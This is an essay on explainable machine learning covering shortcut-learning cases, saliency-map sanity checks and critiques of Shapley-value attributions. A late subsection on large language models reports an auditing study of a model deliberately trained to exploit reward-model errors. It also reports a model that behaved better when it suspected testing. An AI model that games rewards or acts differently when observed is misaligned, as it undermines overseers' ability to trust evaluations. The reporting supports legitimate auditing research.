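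## The reply that models already in use must be debugged

Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model is most helpful to an organization that has not built a model yet. A bank that already runs a complex model has to find that model's faults. Defenders of post-hoc explanation argue that their methods suit this job, partly because an engineer needs less from an explanation than a defendant or a patient does. If an explanation points to something suspicious, the engineer can alter the input and see whether the prediction changes, so a false lead wastes only some time. An explanation that misses a fault does more harm, because the engineer may stop looking.

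Rudin accepts part of this argument. She grants that an explanation could have revealed that the X-ray network relied on the word "portable", but she thinks an explained black box is harder to troubleshoot than a single readable model. Most of the evidence concerns such spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no bearing on the real task. Developers usually test a model on data held back from training, but if those data come from the same source, they contain the same pattern and the model passes.

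### How organizations use explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not use explanation tools, and most of these struggled to find out why their models performed badly. The others described how their organizations used explanations of individual predictions. The most common users were engineers, who mainly checked their own models before release. Few organizations showed explanations to the people affected by the predictions. Feature attribution was the most popular method, usually with Shapley values, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation.

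One firm in the survey helps lenders explain credit-risk models. Before a launch, risk analysts review the Shapley values to check that the model uses the features a person would use. Another company analyzes video of drivers' faces. Its heatmaps showed that a detector of raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could review the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames. The company now sometimes trains a separate network for each sign of drowsiness, such as a yawn or closed eyes, and combines the results in a simple model, a step toward the kind of model Rudin recommends.

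Many of these organizations judged an explanation by how well it matched an expert's intuition. The credit-risk firm found LIME less useful than Shapley values because LIME's results were often unexpected. This standard measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and is poor for debugging. A surprising explanation may be wrong, or it may reveal a fault in the model, so a firm that prefers unsurprising explanations will miss some faults. The interviews show who used explanations and why, but not how many faults the explanations revealed.

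### Faults that explanations exposed

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

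A second experiment used a fault already present in the data. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on held-back messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the newsgroup messages, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the web pages, at 69 percent.

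Anyone who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both versions to online workers with no expertise in machine learning, and most picked the better one. Other workers improved the faulty version by marking words for deletion. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes in total and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

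Researchers call a model that relies on such cues a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the person's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through a model and divides its output among the pixels to produce a heatmap. When the first classifier, a deep network, recognized a horse, its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmap of the second, which used an older technique, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had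 a source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture made the second classifier's prediction much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had a fault too. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they examined heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it with a program that sorts a model's heatmaps into groups of similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. The network recognized some airplanes by the borders, mostly plain blue, that software had added to make the pictures square. When the researchers changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

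*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes the COVID-19 networks that relied on side markers. The team trained them in the same way as recently published networks, using 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the team suspected from the start that networks trained this way would take shortcuts.

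The networks' poor results at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, but not which parts of the images the networks were using. Besides the side markers, saliency maps highlighted arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative one and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. When they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, its odds rose about 700-fold.

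Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images at the new hospitals, so testing there could miss a network's reliance on position. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to explain a medical model before hospitals use it.

These networks were hardly in use, however. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals had deployed one such model, COVID-Net, but DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent".

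Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test for one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a program can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, a model could use the same property to do so. The tests found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking the data before training. Such checks need few resources, but they can only find shortcuts based on properties that someone has thought to test.

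### Do the methods depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to detect this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, to destroy what the network had learned. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the labels. A method useful for debugging should produce very different maps after either change.

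Plain derivative maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which takes derivatives with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

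These results rule out certain methods for debugging but not saliency maps in general. They also do not undermine the finding about the horse pictures, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it without relying on heatmaps, by editing the photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the model's answer.

### Confirming a suspected fault

Researchers next planted faults in networks to see which ones explanations would reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified scenes with no animal in them with 97 percent accuracy. All the attribution methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, gave weight to the background.

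The methods also did badly on another common fault, mislabeled training data. When the researchers trained a network with 10 percent of the labels wrong, its explanations for the mislabeled pictures looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels. This is not surprising, since a map of where the evidence is in a picture of a dog may look the same whether the network has learned to call it a dog or a bird.

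They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. Across three explanation methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second model's explanations highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

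In all these tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag can choose images that have the tag and check whether the maps highlight it, but one who has never thought of the tag may not choose those images.

To explain the loan-risk formula's score for an applicant with high debt but no late payment, LIME makes a copy of the applicant without the debt. The score falls from 3 to 0, so LIME gives the debt all the weight. A developer who explained only such cases would never learn that the model counts late payments, or that it adds four points when someone has both high debt and a late payment. If those four points were a mistake, even perfectly faithful explanations of these cases would not reveal it.

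### Finding an unsuspected fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on dog photographs, knee X-rays and hand X-rays, using the hand X-rays to estimate the age of a child's bones. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every image in one category. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same mark to other images made it assign more than 85 percent of them to that category, and as sound if the figure was below 10 percent for all three marks.

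When an image had a tag or stripes, the attribution methods generally highlighted the mark. They were much less reliable for the blur, which has no clear outline. They also produced false alarms, often highlighting a tag even when the network was sound and did not use it.

To imitate an engineer who does not know about the mark, the researchers made attribution maps only for images without it and compared the maps from faulty and sound networks. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault, but their scores are hard to interpret. When the mark was a tag, three of the four attribution methods gave maps with a similarity between 0.32 and 0.42, where 1 means identical. That is weak similarity by the researchers' own guide, so the maps did differ. But a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag, and an engineer would not know what the difference meant.

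The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other, and asked everyone how likely they were to recommend each model. Among people who were not warned, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named, so it can only test for faults that somebody has already thought of.

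Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about unknown faults than people can see. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate program to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. The program was right between 71 and 89 percent of the time on networks not used in its training, depending on the artifact and the type of explanation, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did well with heatmaps even on some images without the artifact.

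This shows that the information is there, but not that a developer could use it. The program had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, all labeled as faulty, and a developer looking for an unknown fault has no such examples. The grouping method of Lapuschkin and colleagues is more practical in this respect because it needs no labeled faults, only a person who can recognize that a group looks wrong.

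The airplane borders and the horse tags are therefore the best evidence that explanations can reveal faults nobody suspected. The COVID-19 study is weaker evidence, since the researchers expected shortcuts but did not know which ones. These cases do not show how often explanations reveal such faults, because people seldom publish their failures to find a fault. Researchers can measure the success rate fairly by planting faults, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that results from such tests might not carry over to real debugging.

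### What an interpretable model shows directly

The critics' best answer is a medical case from the mid-1990s, when a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

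The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

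Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM with pairwise terms on data from 14,199 of these patients. The asthma effect was one of its 56 terms, and a doctor could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others, possibly because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody realized this at the time because the rule-learning program produced no rules about either condition.

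People found these unsuspected faults by reading the model. They did not have to choose the right patients' predictions to explain or wonder whether an explanation was faithful, but they still needed medical knowledge to judge whether each curve was appropriate. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but not for deciding who needs that care.

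The method works well here because each of the 46 inputs has a medical meaning. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for a single pixel of an X-ray. A simpler model does not necessarily avoid the fault either. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on features that a network had extracted, and both did just as badly at new hospitals. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) prefers interpretable models in medicine but doubts that very simple ones are feasible for such tasks, and favors deep networks with interpretable components.

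The pneumonia case also suggests that an organization with a black box could immediately train a GAM on the same data, look for suspicious curves, and then test the black box by changing the corresponding inputs, for example by adding asthma to a patient's record. This would help engineers who do not suspect a fault decide what to test for. The GAM would not explain the black box, though, and the black box could have faults that the GAM lacks.

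### Large language models

Developers of large language models can't replace them with a scoring system or a GAM, so they have strong reasons to look for faults in the models they have. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network they train to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. Since developers apply the tool to a finished model, it is a form of post-hoc explanation.

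Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested such tools in a game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, as an outside auditor might, did not find it.

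The teams knew that something was wrong but had to discover what it was. The test does not show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data and the fourth team could not.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) gives a clearer example of what internal tools can add to tests of behavior. Before release, testers noticed that the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. This made its good behavior hard to interpret, since it might have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with this suspicion, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. Reading its answers could not have shown that its good behavior partly depended on these features. However, suppressing a feature can also disturb other parts of the computation, so the size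 of the change does not reliably show how the model would behave in real use.

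## The reply that Shapley values rest on axioms

A common complaint about feature attributions is that they are arbitrary. LIME, for instance, can explain the same loan applicant's score in two ways, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them. Defenders of SHAP can answer with a theorem that only one way of dividing a prediction among the features meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions.

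The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the theorem, which concerns games in which players cooperate and then share what they have earned, in 1953. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace its use in statistics to a 1987 proposal for dividing the credit for a regression's accuracy among its inputs. They are also among the main critics of using it to explain predictions.

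### How the formula divides a prediction

Imagine that a lender learns an applicant's features one at a time. Each new fact changes the score the lender expects, and the feature gets credit for that change. The credit depends on the order in which the facts arrive, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For feature i, the formula is

φi = the sum, over all sets S that leave out i, of [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

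Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the value function v gives the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in v when feature i is added to S.

Take the loan applicant with both marks, whose score is 9. If the lender knows nothing, the expected score is the average, 3.5. If the lender knows only about the late payment, the score could be 2 or 9, which averages 5.5. If the lender knows only about the debt, it could be 3 or 9, which averages 6. With two features there are two orders:

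| Order | Late payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 5.5 − 3.5 = 2 | 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 |
| High debt first | 9 − 6 = 3 | 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3 |

The late payment therefore gets 2.5 points and the high debt gets 3. Together they make 5.5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

### Why only one division is possible

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, list the four classical axioms:

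- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount, which here is the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, a feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. The loan-risk formula shows why. By linearity, we can divide its three terms separately. The term 2·x1 is 2 for this applicant and 1 on average, so there is one point to share. Debt adds nothing to this term, so it gets zero by the dummy axiom, and the late payment gets the whole point by efficiency. Likewise, debt gets all of the 1.5 points from 3·x2. The interaction, 4·x1·x2, is 4 for this applicant and 1 on average. The two features play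 identical parts in it, so they split the three points equally by symmetry. The axioms therefore determine the totals, which are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for the late payment and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 for the debt. The general proof also breaks a game into simple pieces, and the other axioms determine how to divide each one.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee restated the theorem for explanations. They noted that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then proved that only one method of this form has the following three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the numbers add up to the model's prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes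 so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall.

Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness is mostly a technical condition, which the existing methods already met. Consistency is the more substantial requirement. If the lender raised the interaction from 4 points to 6, a late payment would never count for less than before and would sometimes count for more. Its Shapley share would rise from 2.5 to 3.25, whereas an explanation that lowered its share would be misleading.

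Any other method of this form must therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both. For example, LIME's 4·x1 + 5·x2 − 1 gives 8 for the applicant whose score is 9.

This seemed to refute the charge that the attributions were arbitrary, because anyone who preferred a different attribution now had to name the property they would give up. The theorem does not address Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much, since it shows how to divide a prediction among the features but not whether that division tells people what they need to know.

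### Exact values for tree models

The formula takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every added feature. A model with 30 features has more than a billion of them. For most models, programs sample some of the sets or orders and estimate the rest. Two runs can then give different explanations of the same prediction, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that the theorem removed.

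In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee found a way around this for tree ensembles, which are among the most popular models for tabular data. These models, such as random forests and boosted trees, add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. The algorithm, TreeSHAP, sends an applicant down each tree. When the tree tests a known feature, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. It tracks all the sets of known features together, so it doesn't have to run the model separately for each set or use sampling.

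Comparing TreeSHAP with the Saabas method, an earlier technique for trees, shows what averaging over orders achieves. The Saabas method follows only the applicant's path through the tree and credits each change in the average score to the feature just tested. Suppose two engineers store the loan-risk formula as trees, one testing for late payments first and the other testing for debt first. Every applicant gets the same score from both trees. But for the applicant with both late payments and debt, the Saabas method gives late payment 2 and debt 3.5 with the first tree, and late payment 3 and debt 2.5 with the second. TreeSHAP gives late payment 2.5 and debt 3 with both. As *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains, Saabas values always add up correctly, but they must violate consistency because they do not average over all orders.

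TreeSHAP's values are exact for its own way of handling unknown features. It uses branch weights to estimate the average among applicants who share the known features, and the estimate can differ from the actual average. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, cite research showing that the algorithm is unsound for computing Shapley values as SHAP originally defined them.

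### What it means not to know a feature

The axioms determine how to divide the amounts that the value function supplies, but not what those amounts are. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place.

Suppose a lender's score is 10·x1. The database also contains x2, which always equals x1 but is not used in the formula. Both are 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the other half, so the average score is 5. An applicant with x1 = x2 = 1 scores 10, which leaves five points above the average to divide between x1 and x2.

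One standard choice is the interventional value function. It keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any correlation between the known and unknown features. Knowing x2 then leaves the expected score at 5, so x1 gets all five points and x2 gets none. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the general rule that a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. For x1, that is 10·(1 − 0.5) = 5. A similar result holds for GAMs without interactions.

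The other standard choice is the conditional value function, which averages the score over the applicants who share the known values. Anyone with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected score from 5 to 10. Whichever feature comes first gets all five points, so each gets 2.5 on average.

Both answers satisfy all four axioms. The dummy axiom does not rule out the 2.5 points for x2, because learning x2 changes the expected score under the conditional value function. The axioms do not settle whether a feature that the formula never uses deserves half the credit.

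People who use SHAP may not know which answer they are getting. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. But KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from the same paper, draws the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it estimates interventional values, according to Kumar and colleagues. They count the original TreeSHAP as conditional, but a tree that never tests x2 contains no information about it, so TreeSHAP would also give x2 zero.

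*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a third common choice, which fills in missing features from one fixed reference case. The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, as in the loan-risk example, but a fixed reference can still change the result. If the reference is an applicant with neither a late payment nor high debt, the applicant with both gets 4 for the late payment and 5 for the debt, instead of 2.5 and 3. If the reference is an applicant with only high debt, the applicant with both gets 6 for the late payment and 0 for the debt.

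Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a justification. They particularly object to versions that give credit to features the model never uses. Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, uses a fixed reference, has a separate uniqueness proof, and gives no credit to unused features. But the user still has to choose the reference, and the loan example shows that this choice can determine which feature ranks first.

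"Meaningless" is too strong, because the theorem still rules out the Saabas method's dependence on how an engineer happened to arrange a tree. But it does not determine which comparison a user should make.

The user also has to choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for models that produce a score, a probability and a final decision. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 2, it refuses exactly the applicants with high debt. The Shapley value of the late payment is then zero for the decision, although it is 2.5 for the score. A refused applicant who receives an explanation of the score may spend months clearing the late payment and still be refused.

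### Problems with both choices

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the conditional and interventional versions "a catch-22". Computing conditional values exactly requires knowing how the features vary together for every possible set of known features. With many features, nobody has enough data for that, so the explainer must build more models of the data, and these can be wrong too.

Conditional values also depend on which columns count as features. Suppose the lender's database stores the debt mark twice, under different names. In a third of the orders, the late payment comes first and adds 2 points. In the rest, it follows at least one copy of the debt mark and adds 3, so its value rises from 2.5 to about 2.67. Each copy of the debt mark gets about 1.42, for a total of 2.83, compared with 3 for the single mark. The late payment now ranks first, although no applicant's score has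 changed.

In this example, anyone would notice the duplicate and delete it. Kumar and colleagues are more concerned about an audit in which a harmless-looking feature perfectly matches a legally sensitive one. Two auditors who disagree about whether to include the harmless-looking feature would report different influence for the sensitive one.

As a remedy, Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to average only over feature orders that place causes before their effects, so that a feature that merely follows from another gets no credit. Their method gives up the symmetry axiom and requires the user to know something about the causes. Kumar and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to how much the user knows.

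Interventional values avoid these difficulties but require the model to score people who could not exist. If a model's inputs include income, loan size and the ratio between them, changing only one of them produces an impossible applicant. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them is more or less arbitrary, yet it affects the explanation of a real applicant's score.

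Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom. Without it, the Shapley value is no longer the only rule that satisfies the other three axioms. Another is to give zero to every dummy feature and divide the total equally among the rest, which would give each of the loan applicant's marks 2.75 points. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook. It is not obvious why explanations of a single model should have to follow a rule for adding games together.

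They acknowledge that linearity is useful for models that are themselves sums. Equal division would usually give both features in 100·x1 + x2 the same credit, which is absurd. But they object that the Shapley value can be just as uninformative about models that are not sums. Take the model x1·x2, where the features are independent and average zero. A person with x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.5 gets a prediction of 5, and each feature gets a credit of 2.5. Yet raising x2 by one would add 10 to the prediction, while raising x1 by one would add only 0.5.

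An equal split is defensible here, because the expected prediction stays at zero until both values are known. The example shows that a Shapley value is a poor guide to what a person should change. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. That person might reasonably infer that a higher x would help, but any change in x would lower the prediction from its maximum of 2.

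### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, who study explanation with formal logic, make a more radical criticism. They start from abductive explanations, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction but no longer guarantee it if any value is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang expect a measure of importance to be zero for irrelevant features and only for those, but Shapley values are often nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones.

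Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two independent yes-or-no features. If x1 is 1, the model outputs 1. If x1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0. When both features are 1, x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, yet the Shapley value of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 0.25.

The average output is 0.75. Learning x1 first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning x2 first raises it to 1.25, and learning x1 afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss for x1 cancel out. Because the features are independent, the interventional and conditional versions give the same result, so choosing between them would not help. Létoffé and colleagues also report continuous models with the same problem.

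To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every function of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output, except the two that always give the same answer. This left 65,534 functions, each with 16 possible inputs.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value | 99.67% |
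| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value of all | 1.90% |

These percentages are higher than the rate for single predictions, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs has the problem. Marques-Silva and Huang found an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one in 105,184 of more than a million combinations of function and input, or about one in ten at most. These functions also aren't a sample of the models that people train, and no one knows whether the rate for real models is higher or lower.

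Huang and Marques-Silva's next paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that the problem extends beyond tiny functions. For any number of features above a small minimum, there are functions whose top-ranked feature is irrelevant. NeurIPS, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected this one. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, accepted a revised version of the earlier argument.

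One of their simpler constructions reads naturally as a lending rule. Under a lenient policy, the lender refuses only applicants with both a late payment and high debt. Under a strict policy, it refuses everyone with a late payment. While using the strict policy, the lender accepts an applicant who has no late payment and does not have high debt. The policy is irrelevant to this decision, because the lender accepts anyone without a late payment under either one. But if refusal counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, the policy's Shapley value is 0.083, a small push toward refusal.

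### Relevance and average contribution

The lending rule also suggests a reply to Marques-Silva and Huang. The strict policy makes refusal more likely for applicants in general, and 0.083 reflects that. It would be wrong only as a measure of whether the policy made any difference to this applicant. Logical relevance concerns what is enough to guarantee one prediction, whereas a Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction changes, on average, as the features become known. The counterexamples prove that the two can differ, but not that either is the correct meaning of importance.

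Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this reply. They mention that tools such as SHAP may aim to rank features rather than find a sufficient set, but respond that the ranking is misleading when it places an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Whether it misleads depends on what people have been told to expect. The critics have a good point here, because early advocates promised too much. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions in 2010, wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for a feature that adds nothing to any set of features. A feature that doesn't affect one applicant's result can still affect the expected result when some of that applicant's other features are unknown.

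Someone who wants to know which inputs determined a decision should therefore not rely on standard SHAP values. In the example of Létoffé and colleagues, a person who asked why the output was 1 would hear that x2 mattered and x1 did not, which is the reverse of the truth.

### Repaired scores

The logical critics have proposed replacements that keep Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues change only the value function, so that a set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their two-feature example, x1 is worth 1 alone, x2 is worth 0 alone, and both together are worth 1, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In general, a feature gets a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The dispute is therefore less about the axioms than the titles of these papers suggest.

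The corrected scores are hard to compute. For a complex model, it is usually infeasible to check whether a set of values guarantees the prediction for every possible input. A program called nuSHAP instead checks a sample of inputs, such as the training data, so its guarantee covers only that sample. It also estimates the average over orders by sampling.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small decision tree that classifies irises and practically zero for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They take these results as evidence against SHAP, but the two programs use different value functions and so measure different things. Low overlap alone does not show which ranking is more useful.

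Another weakness of the corrected scores is that they give no credit to a set of features that doesn't fully guarantee the prediction. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, concede that this is too coarse. In their example, a model has three features, and changing any one of them doesn't change the prediction. Seven inputs that differ in two features do change it: one differs in features 1 and 2, four in features 1 and 3, and two in features 2 and 3. Fixing any two features guarantees the prediction, so the corrected scores give each feature a third.

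Their finer version, called AxFi, counts how many of the seven exceptions a set of fixed features rules out. Fixing feature 3 rules out six, while fixing feature 2 rules out only three. Applying the Shapley formula to these counts gives the three features shares in the ratio 2.5 to 1.5 to 3. Huang and colleagues show how to compute AxFi efficiently for decision trees. For other models, even listing the exceptions can take too long.

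### Matching the value function to the question

The most common defense of Shapley values is that users should choose the value function that suits their question. In the example where x2 always equals x1, an engineer who wants to know which inputs the code uses should choose the interventional version, which gives x2 zero credit. An auditor may prefer the conditional version. Suppose x1 is a neighborhood and x2 is membership of a minority that lives only there. The formula never uses x2, but its scores follow group membership exactly, and the conditional version reflects this by giving x2 half the credit. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of refusing loans to minority neighborhoods, as the classic case where such indirect influence matters.

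Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar argument about measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. A house's floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely should discount both, but someone who only wants useful predictors should not.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues think that, whatever the purpose, a feature should get zero exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Shapley values don't meet this requirement. In one simulation, two features were correlated at 0.6 and only one affected the outcome, but the other still received some of the credit. The requirement is itself awkward when two features are exact copies. Neither adds anything to the other, so both would get zero even if they determine the outcome completely. Reyero Lobo and colleagues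 assume that the analyst has already removed such duplicates.

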